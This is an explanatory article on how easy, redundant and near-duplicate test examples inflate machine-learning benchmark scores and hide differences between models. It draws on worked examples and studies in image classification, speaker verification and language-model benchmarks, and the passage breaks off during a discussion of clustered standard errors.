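# Easy and redundant test examples: how they inflate accuracy, and how to choose harder evaluation sets

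## What a test score estimates and what makes an example easy

In machine learning, a test set is a collection of examples with known answers that developers keep out of a model's training and use afterwards to measure its accuracy, the share of examples it gets right. A test set that many groups use to compare their models is a benchmark.

Accuracy depends on both the model and the examples in the test set. If most of the examples are easy or nearly identical to one another, a model can score very well and still fail often on more varied or more difficult inputs. The usual remedy is to choose or write harder examples, but this creates other problems. For instance, hard examples more often have wrong reference answers, and a test full of them may look nothing like the inputs the model receives in use.

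Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, suggest that Woody Bledsoe may have been the first person to hold back examples for testing. Not long after 1959, he received characters handwritten by 50 people, developed his program on the characters from 40 of them, and tested it on those from the other ten. Most developers now split their data at random. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes the standard method, which is to set aside perhaps a third of the data, train on the rest, and use the held-out data only once, because anyone who keeps adjusting a model after seeing its test results is fitting it to those examples.

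How the data is split also determines what the score estimates. Hardt and Recht describe an American collection of handwritten digits in which the training digits came from Census Bureau employees and the test digits from high school students. The original test therefore measured how well a program trained on the employees' writing could read the students' writing. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups before dividing them again. Both groups' writing therefore appears in the training and test sets of MNIST, the best-known digit benchmark, which probably makes its test easier.

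### An average with equal weights

For a test set of n examples, where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its official answer and f the model,

accuracy = (1/n) · Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ],

and the bracket counts as 1 when the model's answer matches the official one and 0 when it does not. Every example has the weight 1/n. In a set of 10,000, each is worth a hundredth of a percentage point, whether it is trivial or very difficult, and whether it is unique or the fiftieth near-copy of the same photograph. Lalor, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty*, ask what a model has really "solved" if it does well only because a dataset is all easy. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, put the same observation in mathematical form: a benchmark spreads a fixed amount of weight along a scale from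 easy to hard, each question adding an equal share at its own level, and the score is the model's performance averaged over that spread.

The average score on a test set is usually meant to estimate how well a model would do on a target distribution, the mix of inputs about which someone wants to draw a conclusion, such as the photographs users will upload or the questions they will ask. Nobody can test a model on all of those inputs, so the test set stands in for them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions for a score to estimate a model's expected performance on new examples. The model must be independent of the test data, the test examples must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. The test set doesn't need to be very large. With 10,000 examples, a 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends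 at most about one percentage point either way, according to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019).

A test set can meet all of those conditions and still contain only easy examples. For instance, a score on ten thousand questions drawn independently from a large pool of trivial questions is a very good estimate of accuracy on trivial questions. That estimate is useful to the extent that the pool resembles the target distribution.

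Benchmark designers rarely draw examples at random, so a test set is often not very close to a random sample of any population. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes them as choosing examples deliberately, typically for a range of difficulty, clear wording and answers that a grader can verify. ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, has 1,000 categories, and 120 of them are dog breeds. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that the curators wanted these fine distinctions to make the test harder. With the same number of photographs in each category, dogs account for 12% of the score, which is a large share for a general measure of image recognition. For some tasks, even defining the population is hard. Hardt and Recht give the example of drawing a random sample of spoken English sentences.

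### Decision boundary and margin

Suppose a depot charges extra for parcels over 20 kg. A scale weighs each parcel, and a classifier marks it "heavy" if the reading is above 20 kg and "light" otherwise. The scale's readings scatter around the true weight in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 kg, so about two in three fall within a kilogram of the true weight.

The decision boundary of a classifier is the set of inputs at which it switches from one answer to another. Here it is a single point, 20 kg. An example's margin is its distance from the boundary. If a parcel's true weight has margin d and the noise has standard deviation σ, the chance of error is Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With σ = 1 kg, a parcel of 20.2 kg gets the wrong mark 42% of the time. The chance falls to 16% at 21 kg and to 0.13%, or about one weighing in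 740, at 23 kg.

The scale is the same in all three cases, but its accuracy would be 99.9% on a test set of 23 kg parcels and 58% on a test set of 20.2 kg parcels.

The same idea applies to real classifiers, whose boundaries lie in spaces of many dimensions. If a linear classifier decides by the sign of a weighted sum ⟨w, x⟩, the distance of an input x from its boundary is |⟨w, x⟩| / ‖w‖. With several classes, the boundary consists of the inputs for which at least two classes tie for the highest predicted probability. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) starts from this definition in its analysis of language models. Errors tend to concentrate at the boundary. *Structure of Classifier Boundaries* (2022) examined a classifier of genetic sequences and found that 65% of its wrong decisions lay on the boundary, compared with 23% of its right ones.

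Examples near a boundary also provide most of the information about where it lies. If a second scale had its threshold at 20.3 kg, the two would disagree only about readings between 20 and 20.3 kg, and a test on 23 kg parcels would barely distinguish them. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) makes the general point that a small shift of the boundary changes the answer only for points near it.

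### Whose boundary, and difficult for whom

So far the scale's threshold has matched the real limit. But a model's boundary, where its answer changes, usually differs from the true boundary, where the right answer changes. Suppose someone sets the threshold to 21.5 kg by mistake. The table gives the chance of error for this mis-set scale, the original one, and an instrument with half the noise.

| True weight | Original scale (threshold 20, noise 1 kg) | Better scale (threshold 20, noise 0.5 kg) | Mis-set scale (threshold 21.5, noise 1 kg) |
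|---|---|---|---|
| 19 kg | 16% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 20.2 kg | 42% | 34% | 90% |
| 21 kg | 16% | 2.3% | 69% |
| 23 kg | 0.13% | about one in a billion | 6.7% |

The 20.2 kg parcel is close to the true boundary but 1.3 kg below the mis-set scale's threshold, and that scale misclassifies it nine times in ten. Choosing difficult examples by their closeness to the mis-set scale's threshold would select parcels of about 21.5 kg and tend to miss the ones it gets wrong most reliably. "Far from the boundary" can therefore mean that an example is clear-cut, or only that a model is confident about it.

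In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) use "decision boundary" to mean the true boundary, and ask how closely a model's boundary matches it. They worry about gaps in the data. If the depot's records contained no parcels between 15 and 25 kg, the mis-set scale would score above 99.9%, just as the correct one would. A random split would not help, because the training and test sets would have the same gap.

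The table also shows that difficulty, the likelihood that an example gets a wrong answer, depends on the model as well as the example. Halving the scale's noise turns the 21 kg parcel from a moderately hard example into an easy one. Recht and colleagues express this relation by giving the chance of a correct answer as Φ(s − τ), where s is the model's skill and τ the example's difficulty. They offer the formula as a plausible illustration, and it assumes that the same examples are hard for all models. That assumption can fail, as it does for the two scales here. Parcels of 19 and 21 kg are equally difficult for the original scale, but with the mis-set scale the 21 kg parcel is over a hundred times as likely as the 19 kg one to get a wrong answer.

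People and models can also differ in which examples they find hard. When Recht and colleagues built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, models did worse on it than on the original, but human accuracy did not differ significantly between the two, even on the images that were hardest for models. Lalor and colleagues estimated difficulty from the answers of about a thousand people and found that it predicted fairly well, with some exceptions, which sentences neural networks would get wrong. Difficulty for people and difficulty for models therefore overlap only partly, so a claim that an example is hard needs to specify for whom. Difficulty can be measured in several ways, from simple failure rates to statistical models of ability.

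### Hard, ambiguous and mislabelled examples

A 20.2 kg parcel is hard to classify, but it has a definite answer, which a better scale will find more often. Some examples have no such answer. Hardt and Recht discuss predicting the sex of abalone, a kind of sea snail, from the number of rings on the shell. In their simplified data, the best rule is to guess male for up to eight rings and female for nine or more. It still makes many mistakes because most ring counts have nearly equal numbers of males and females. No other rule based on ring count would do better, so only another measurement could reduce the errors.

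Ambiguity in language and images is less clear-cut. Among the film reviews that Lalor and colleagues studied, "The stupidest, most insulting movie of 2002's first quarter" is labeled negative and was very easy. "Still, it gets the job done - a sleepy afternoon rental" is also labeled negative but was difficult. The reviewer somewhat recommends renting the film, so a model that answers "positive" is arguably not wrong. *Learning from Ambiguous Data with Hard Labels* (2025) observes that common practice is still to assume one correct label per example. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet photographs have more than one plausible label.

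With a label error, the right answer is clear but the official one is wrong. Suppose a clerk records the 23 kg parcel as light. The original scale now "fails" on it 99.9% of the time, far more often than on the 20.2 kg parcel, although it is as easy to weigh as before. A ranking by failure rate would list this parcel as the hardest example. Hard examples can also be mistaken for label errors. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) warns that people who clean their data by removing whatever is difficult for a model will lose good hard examples along with the bad labels.

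Examples can also be difficult because they are unusual. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, separate mislabelled examples from two kinds of unusual input. Atypical inputs, such as a photograph of an object from a rare angle, belong to the distribution, and a dataset may need more of them. Out-of-distribution inputs, such as a picture of a dog among handwritten digits, come from a different source and are probably there by accident.

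### Three meanings of overstated generalisation

In the textbook sense, a model generalises when its performance on training examples carries over to new examples from the same distribution. Critics who write that a test score overstates generalisation often mean something broader, and it matters which sense they intend.

People who say that easy examples inflate a test score may mean that the score is higher than the model's accuracy in use. For example, a model that is right on 99% of easy inputs and 60% of hard ones scores 95.1% on a test with nine easy examples for every hard one. If users' inputs have the same mix, the model's accuracy in use is also 95.1%, and the score isn't inflated. If half of their inputs are hard, accuracy in use is 79.5%, and the score is badly misleading. A test of only hard examples would give 60%, which is too low in both cases. Whether a score is inflated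 therefore depends on the target distribution, the mix of inputs we want the score to reflect, and choosing that mix is a separate problem.

Another complaint is that the score overstates accuracy under harder or new conditions. This can be true even of a perfectly representative test. It can also be true when the conditions have hardly changed. Recht and colleagues drew three new ImageNet test sets from one pool of photographs, removed the wrong labels from each, and found that average accuracy varied by 14 percentage points depending on how readily human annotators had recognised the pictures. Model rankings carry over to new conditions better than scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka, reviewing the evidence on ImageNet, conclude that it supports inferences about which models are better at classifying images, but not about their error rates elsewhere.

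The strongest conclusion people draw from a test score is that the model has learned a concept, such as arithmetic or irony, when it may not have. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain that exams can test whether people understand a concept because human misunderstandings are few and regular. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions are enough to reveal the mistake. If language models misunderstand things in other ways, correct answers to the same questions are much weaker evidence of understanding. The seven models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, defined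 concepts correctly 94% of the time, but after a correct definition they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example. Mancoridis and colleagues grant that a model that scores 95% on one sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another, so the score is a sound forecast of exam results, but it doesn't establish that the model understands the concepts.

Harder examples do not necessarily settle that last question. Suppose the depot replaces its scale with a camera that estimates weight from the size of the box. The camera will do well as long as big boxes are heavy and small ones are light, and adding parcels of 20.2 kg would mostly show that it is imprecise. To find out that the camera does not measure weight at all, the depot needs to test it on a large empty box and a small one packed with lead, which any scale could weigh easily.

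## How easy examples raise the score and hide differences between models

Suppose that 90% of a test's examples are easy and 10% are hard. Models A and B both get 99% of the easy ones right. On the hard ones, A gets 50% and B gets 70%. Their total scores are

A: 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 50% = 94.1%

B: 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 70% = 96.1%.

The easy examples contribute 89.1 points to each total, so both totals look excellent even though A fails on half of the hard examples. B's 20-point lead on the hard examples shrinks to 2 points in the totals. In general, if a share h of the test is hard, a gap of d points on the hard examples adds h × d points to the gap between the totals.

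Error rates preserve more of the difference. A is wrong on 5.9% of the whole test and B on 3.9%, so B makes 34% fewer mistakes, compared with 40% fewer on the hard examples alone. If neither model made mistakes on the easy examples, the reduction on the whole test would also be 40%. But a reader still has to decide whether the 2-point gap is real or due to chance.

### How many examples it takes to detect the gap

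The formula for the number of examples needed appears both in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and in Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. When two models answer the same examples, an evaluator can compare them one example at a time. Let D be 1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 if both are right or both wrong. The number of examples needed is then

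n = (z₁ + z₂)² · σ² / δ²,

where δ is the gap between the models' accuracies, σ² is the variance of D, and z₁ and z₂ depend on how much risk of error the evaluator accepts. With the usual settings (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap), the first factor is about 7.85.

Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, a gap one tenth as large would need a hundred times as many examples if the variance stayed the same. The actual increase is smaller because two models rarely disagree on easy examples, which lowers the variance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that the noise in a paired comparison depends on how often the models disagree, not on how hard the benchmark is.

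The table applies the formula to A and B for different shares of hard examples, assuming that the two models' mistakes on them are independent. For the easy examples, it covers two cases, one in which both models get the same 1% wrong and one in which their mistakes are independent.

| Share of hard examples | Gap between totals | Examples needed, same slips | Examples needed, independent slips |
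|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 points | 91 | 91 |
| 50% | 10 points | 189 | 197 |
| 10% | 2 points | 974 | 1,323 |
| 1% | 0.2 points | about 9,800 | about 48,300 |

If 10% of the examples are hard and both models make the same slips on the easy ones, the test needs 974 examples, about 97 of them hard. A purely hard test would need 91, so the easy examples mostly waste time and money. They do more damage if the models slip independently, because every easy example that only one model gets wrong adds noise. When only 1% of the examples are hard, most of the noise comes from these slips, and the test needs 48,300 examples, about 483 of them hard.

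Readers who have only the published totals can't match the answers example by example, so they need more examples to compare two models. With 10% hard examples, they would need about 1,825 examples for each model. On 40 real pairs of models, Kotawala found that the paired method typically needed less than half as many examples as the unpaired one.

In Miller's worked example, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. A 1,000-question test with 10% hard examples would be barely large enough to detect B's lead if the slips coincide, and too small if they don't.

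Many published rankings fall short of this standard. Kotawala found that the tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, were too small to resolve 11 of 40 comparisons with the usual settings. The same was true of four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions. Easy questions may not explain all of these cases, since some of the models could be about equally good.

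### Questions that separate no models

Some benchmarks contain many questions that don't help to compare current models. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports the answers of twelve models to 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. A question that k models get right separates k(12 − k) of the 66 possible pairs of models. That is 36 pairs if six models succeed, 11 if all but one do, and none if they all succeed or all fail. All twelve models got 143 questions right and another five wrong, so 36.5% of the benchmark didn't separate any pair. A group of 134 questions, a third of the total, provided 68.9% of the separations.

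The 143 easy questions could still be useful to a bank that wants to know whether a model has the basic rules right. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* notes that expert effort spent on covering a field doesn't necessarily help tell models apart.

In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 18 benchmarks that ask about images. The average accuracy of twelve models was above 90% on 49.7% of the 23,250 questions. They removed these questions, along with those that models could often answer without seeing the image and those with faulty answers or grading, which left 7,262. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3%, but their order hardly changed. The rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order.

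The discarded questions raised the scores a good deal but did little to distort the ranking of the models. We can't tell how much of the fall in scores came from removing easy questions alone, because the filters worked in different directions. Removing questions with wrong answers, for instance, tends to raise scores. Yuan and colleagues also report that the shorter test discriminates 78% better, but they measure this by the coefficient of variation, the spread of the scores divided by their average. A lower average increases that figure even if the spread stays the same. The saving in computing time is easier to interpret. One model took 775 hours of GPU time to run on the original benchmarks, and the new test has 69% fewer questions.

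### When the order of two models reverses

Now suppose B gets 95% of the easy examples right instead of 99%, while A still gets 99%. A wins 94.1% to 92.5% if 10% of the test is hard, but B wins 82.5% to 74.5% if half of it is hard.

If A leads by e points on easy examples and B leads by d points on hard ones, their overall scores are equal when the share of hard examples is e / (e + d), and B ranks higher above that share. Here the share is 4 / (4 + 20), or one in six. A is the better choice for someone when fewer than one in six of their inputs are hard, and B is better when more are.

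This can't happen if the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), the formula from the previous section, where s is a model's skill and τ is an example's difficulty. Under that formula, the more skilled model has the better chance on every example. Real models don't always fit this formula. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) sorted medical questions into tiers of difficulty and found that OpenAI's codex-mini got 88.5% of the easiest tier right but 98.1% of the next one. A much weaker model got 9.6% of the easy questions right and 13.7% of the medium ones.

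*How Robust are Model Rankings* (Mishra and Arunkumar, 2021) is an early test of how much easy examples affect rankings. Mishra and Arunkumar trained ten models to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then tested them on reviews from a different collection, giving more weight to the difficult ones. A review counted as easy if simple linear classifiers usually got it right. Eight of the ten models changed rank. When they divided the reviews by difficulty into up to five groups, RoBERTa-large, one of the strongest language models of its time, made more errors on the easiest group than GloVe-LSTM, an older network, even though it was more accurate overall.

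The weighted scores were also far below ordinary accuracy, but this is weaker evidence that accuracy was inflated. Several weighting schemes subtract points for wrong answers, which lowers scores however hard the examples are. With equal weights and a penalty as large as the reward, a model with 90% accuracy would score 80. That penalty alone wouldn't change the models' ranking, so the changes in rank must come from the weights.

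More recent evidence suggests that large reversals are unusual. *RankLLM* (2026) ranks language models by a score that gives more credit for difficult questions. The Kendall correlation between this score and plain accuracy was 0.85, so, assuming no ties, about 92% of model pairs came out in the same order. Disagreements were especially common between neighbours in the ranking, which are also the pairs people are most likely to argue about.

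A total score can also hide differences unrelated to difficulty. Two models with 70 billion parameters, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by seven correct answers on 5,761 questions. But Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* that OpenBuddy was better at questions about the order of adjectives, and Smaug at logical deductions about three objects. Breaking a score down by difficulty alone might miss these differences.

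### Hard trials in speaker verification

Speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person, provides a detailed case study. Banks use it to check who is calling. Researchers call each test pair a trial, which is positive if the same person speaks in both recordings and negative if two different people do. The system gives each pair a similarity score and accepts it if the score is above a threshold. It makes a false acceptance when it accepts an impostor and a false rejection when it rejects the right person.

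Lowering the threshold reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances. To get a single number, researchers usually find the threshold at which the two rates are the same and report that rate, the equal error rate.

Li, Wang and Wang (2022), in *Pay Attention to Hard Trials*, argue that most benchmarks contain far too many easy trials because their creators usually pair every recording with every other. With N speakers and K recordings of each, this produces NK(K − 1) positive trials and N(N − 1)K² negative ones, counting each pair in both orders. For 100 speakers with ten recordings each, there are 9,000 positive trials and 990,000 negative ones. Most negative trials pair two people who sound nothing like each other. *C-P Map* (2022), an earlier paper from the same group, compares the scores of such trials with those from a real application, where easy trials are much rarer.

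#### What easy trials do to a comparison

Whether these easy negatives distort the comparison between two systems depends on the threshold. Li and colleagues first prove that they do no harm if the threshold stays fixed. Suppose there are N negative trials, and system I correctly rejects m of them while system II rejects m + k. Now add s easy negatives that both systems reject. The false-acceptance rates become

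(N − m) / (N + s) for system I, and (N − m − k) / (N + s) for system II.

The relative improvement from I to II is the difference between these rates divided by the first rate. The factor N + s cancels, leaving k / (N − m), which does not depend on s. For instance, if system I wrongly accepts 100 of 1,000 impostors and system II accepts 50, their error rates are 10% and 5%. Adding 9,000 easy negatives lowers the rates to 1% and 0.5%, but system II still makes half as many errors.

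The equal error rate behaves differently because the threshold moves. Easy negatives reduce the false-acceptance rate, so the evaluator has to lower the threshold to make the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates equal again. At the lower threshold, both systems accept more of the hard negatives, including many that only the better system used to reject, so the better system's advantage shrinks.

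Li and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulation. They drew 10,000 positive scores from a bell curve centred on 0, and 10,000 negative scores for each system from curves centred on −1 for system I and −1.5 for system II. All three curves had a standard deviation of 1. They then added easy negatives from a curve centred on −3, in batches of 500, until there were 500,000. System II's relative advantage fell steadily. At the start, these distributions imply equal error rates of 30.9% for system I and 22.7% for system II, a relative improvement of 27%. At the end, the rates are about 7.3% and 7.1%, a relative improvement of 3%. Adding easy positives instead had a similar effect.

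Part of this decline occurs instead because the added negatives aren't easy enough for either system to reject all of them, so both make the same extra errors. But even if both systems rejected every added trial, as in the proof, moving the threshold would still cut system II's advantage from 27% to about 14%, so the result would no longer hold.

#### Results on the hard trials

To find the hard trials in existing benchmarks, Li and colleagues built eight baseline systems, four of each of two older designs, and scored every trial with all eight. They then trained a support vector machine to separate positive from negative trials using those scores. This type of classifier finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. The trials that determine the boundary, called support vectors, lie at the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary. Li and colleagues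 kept these as the hard trials, between 9% and 16% of each list. They did not select trials by the errors of the system under test, because that system would then get every selected trial wrong.

The support vector machine was trained on the test trials and their official labels, so the method can't pick hard trials from unlabeled recordings. It also tends to keep label errors, since a mislabeled trial is likely to fall on the wrong side of the boundary. Other selection methods, covered in a later section, have similar problems.

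The table gives the equal error rates of three newer systems on two of the five lists. VoxCeleb1-O is the original test list of a large collection of celebrity speech, and SITW stands for Speakers in the Wild.

| System | VoxCeleb1-O, all trials | VoxCeleb1-O, hard trials | SITW evaluation, all trials | SITW evaluation, hard trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDNN | 3.5% | 23.5% | 6.5% | 33.6% |
| ResNet34 | 1.6% | 11.6% | 3.3% | 17.1% |
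| ResNet34 with attentive pooling | 1.5% | 11.1% | 2.5% | 13.7% |

Error rates on the hard trials are five to seven times as high. The gap between the best and worst of these systems on VoxCeleb1-O also grows, from 2 percentage points to 12. A system with the 1.6% error rate gets more than one in ten of the hard trials wrong, so someone who saw only the 1.6% could wrongly think that the task was nearly solved.

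However, the relative gap between the best and worst systems hardly changed. The best system had 57% less error than the worst on all the VoxCeleb1-O trials and 53% less on the hard ones, whereas the simulation would suggest a larger advantage on the hard trials. The four newer systems also ranked in the same order on the full and hard versions of all five lists. Li and colleagues call this good news for the existing benchmarks, though they tested only well-established techniques.

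One possible explanation is that the VoxCeleb1 lists have fewer easy negatives than the argument assumes. VoxCeleb1-O has 18,802 positive trials and 18,809 negative ones. The SITW evaluation list is much closer to what the argument assumes, with 196 negative trials for every positive one, but even there the best system's advantage only went from 62% on all trials to 59% on the hard ones. The study therefore gives good evidence that easy trials lower the error rate, but little evidence that they have led researchers to prefer the wrong system.

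Error rates on these lists have since fallen a lot. *ReDimNet2+* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) cites a system with an error rate of 0.29% on VoxCeleb1-O and 0.52% on VoxCeleb1-E, a larger list. On VoxCeleb1-H, where the two speakers always have the same sex and nationality, its error rate is 0.99%, still about twice the rate on VoxCeleb1-E.

The top two systems in the 2022 VoxCeleb challenge also changed places, by slight margins, depending on which trials were hard. That year the organisers added positive trials with recordings made years apart, and negative trials in which both recordings had the same background noise. *The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2024) reports that the runner-up had a lower error rate than the winner when only the positive trials were hard (1.18% against 1.33%) and when only the negative ones were (1.15% against 1.35%). When both were hard,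 the winner had the lower error rate (2.07% against 2.28%).

### Saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks

A benchmark gets easier as models improve, even if nobody changes the questions, and eventually the best models may all score about the same. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied how often this has happened in 60 text benchmarks.

A benchmark is called saturated if the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark is stagnant, and better models might still score higher. If the test is valid, saturation may mean that models have mastered the task, so it isn't necessarily bad.

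To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, both written as fractions. For a benchmark with n questions, they calculate

SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ],

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE,

S = exp(−R²).

SE measures the uncertainty in the gap, and R is the gap divided by that uncertainty. The index S is close to 1 when R is small and close to 0 when R is large. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a gap of five problems. Here SE is 0.034, R is 0.30 and S is 0.92.

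They count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, 14 of them in the very high category.

This figure of nearly half depends a lot on how Akhtar and colleagues define the index. The usual formula for a standard error divides by n, the number of test examples, but they divide by √n so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. The 500 problems in Math-500 therefore count as about 22. With n in the formula, its index would be 0.14, and Math-500 would move from the highest of five categories to the second lowest. When they tried this change on all the benchmarks, the ranking by saturation stayed similar (correlation 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category.

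The index also leaves out the second condition. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so every benchmark is automatically at its ceiling. LiveBench, whose creators update it regularly, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation, but they still count LiveBench towards the 29. A more cautious reading is that on nearly half of the benchmarks, the top five models' scores are close together by a generous measure of uncertainty.

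#### What predicted saturation

A benchmark's age and the size of its test set predicted saturation most consistently when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant by itself. One plausible reason is that developers keep tuning their models against the same tests, though the study can't establish the cause.

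Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because having more questions reduces the uncertainty used in the saturation index. But adding questions helps only if they are hard enough that the top models' results differ. Doubling the size of Math-500 with 500 problems that every model gets right would raise its index slightly, from 0.92 to 0.94.

Several features that people often expect to protect a benchmark from saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with private test questions were about as saturated as public ones, but there were only four of them, so this is weak evidence. Open-ended questions prevented saturation no better than multiple choice, and varied wording did no better than fixed templates. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which explains most of the difference. The number of citations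 had no significant effect after controlling for age.

Who wrote the questions seemed to matter, since benchmarks that experts assembled were less saturated than others of a similar age. A few, such as the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, could still distinguish between the top models after years of use.

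## How duplicates and missing variation raise the score

A test set may also be easier than it looks because its examples resemble the training data or one another. If a test example has a near-duplicate in the training data, a model can answer it from memory, which makes the score too high. Near-duplicates within the test set count the same success or failure more than once, which mostly makes the score look more precise than it is. If the training and test examples all share a shortcut (a cue that predicts the label but isn't what the task is about), a model can score well without learning the task.

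### Test examples with a near-duplicate in training

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 test photographs have a near-duplicate in the training set. A model gets 98% of these right and 80% of the other 700. Its score is

0.3 × 98% + 0.7 × 80% = 85.4%,

but it gets only 80% of unfamiliar photographs right. In general, if a share q of the test has near-duplicates in training, and the model's accuracy is a on those examples and b on the rest, the score exceeds b by q × (a − b). Here that is 0.3 × 18, or 5.4 points.

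Some of this excess may arise because frequently copied photographs show their subject more clearly, which would make them easier for any model, even one that had not trained on them. One way to check is to test a model that never trained on the data. If its accuracy is the same on both groups, the other models' advantage on the duplicates probably comes from having trained on them.

In *Scoring, Not Learning*, Leis and Ma (2026) studied photographs from web searches for 1,824 cheese names. The searches often returned the same photograph more than once, sometimes for different cheeses. When Leis and Ma split the files at random by filename, 60.5% of the test images had a pixel-identical copy in the training set. A neural network got 43.8% of the images with copies right and 28.7% of those without. Its overall accuracy was 37.8%, nine points higher than on the images without copies.

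The network failed on more than half of the images it had already seen. A near-duplicate helps a model only if its label matches the test label, and 6,164 groups of duplicates include photographs filed under more than one name. Mismatched labels are therefore one likely reason for the failures.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audits a much more popular benchmark. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, which models have to sort into 16 types, such as letters, invoices and resumes. The best reported accuracy is 98.8%.

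Larson and Leach counted two pages as duplicates if they were scans of the same document, or if they shared a template, such as an order form filled in for two different orders. They included templates because the task is to recognise the type of document, and a model can largely do that from the layout. For each test page, they used an image model to find the ten most similar training pages, then compared the text and visual details of each pair. On 1,472 pairs they had judged by hand, the method made no false matches but missed about one in six duplicate pairs.

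A counterpart in the training set was found for 35.2% of the test pages, and the true share is probably higher. The rate was 82% for specifications, which tend to follow a template, but 4% for handwritten pages.

The table shows what happens to several models' accuracy without these pages. The last column follows from the other two.

| Model | All test pages | Pages without a known duplicate | Pages with a duplicate |
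|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 88.9% | 84.7% | about 97% |
| ResNet-50 (reads the image) | 90.9% | 87.7% | about 97% |
| LayoutLMv3 (reads image, text and layout) | 94.8% | 93.0% | about 98% |
| SigLIP (never trained on RVL-CDIP) | 56.2% | 57.6% | about 54% |

Models trained on RVL-CDIP scored 1.8 to 4.2 points lower without the duplicates. Among the image models that had never trained on the data, SigLIP scored slightly higher and the others changed little, so the remaining pages don't seem to be harder to recognise by sight. But two of the four large language models given only the pages' text, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 7B, also lost more than two points, although they had not trained on RVL-CDIP either. The remaining pages may therefore be somewhat harder to classify from their text, which would explain part of the word-frequency classifier's loss.

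Wrong labels also cause some of the drop in accuracy when duplicates are removed. After Larson and Leach corrected the labels and retrained the models, accuracy was still 0.9 to 3.1 points lower without the duplicates. They estimate that this much of the accuracy came from having seen a duplicate.

That is a small effect for a test with so many duplicates, because LayoutLMv3 already gets 93% of the unfamiliar pages right. By the formula, memorization can add at most seven points on the duplicated pages, which are only a third of the test. The cheese classifier had much more to gain. But a few points can still change a ranking. The word-frequency classifier was 0.2 points ahead of SqueezeNet, a small image network, on all test pages, but 1.1 points behind it on the pages without duplicates.

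### Near-duplicates within the test set

Suppose a test has 100 questions, but ten of them are copies of one question. A model that gets 80% of the other 90 right will score 82% if it can answer the repeated question and 72% if it can't.

Repeated questions raise a test's score if they are easier than the rest and lower it if they are harder. If they are about as hard as the rest, the score is correct on average, but on any single test it can be further off than you would expect from the number of questions. The main harm is therefore that the score looks more precise than it is.

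The usual standard error, which measures how much a score would vary between random samples of questions, assumes that the questions are independent. Miller recommends a version for questions that come in clusters, such as several questions about the same passage. If sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ the average score and n the number of questions, then

SE²(clustered) = SE²(usual) + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

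where the sum covers all ordered pairs of different questions from the same cluster. If a model tends to get both questions of a pair right or both wrong, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If its results within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

With clusters of equal size, this leads to a simple rule. Let m be the number of questions in each cluster, ρ the correlation between two scores in the same cluster and σ² the variance of a single score. There are n(m − 1) ordered pairs, and each adds ρσ² on average, so

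SE² = (σ²/n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Statisticians call the expression in square brackets the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would provide the same precision:

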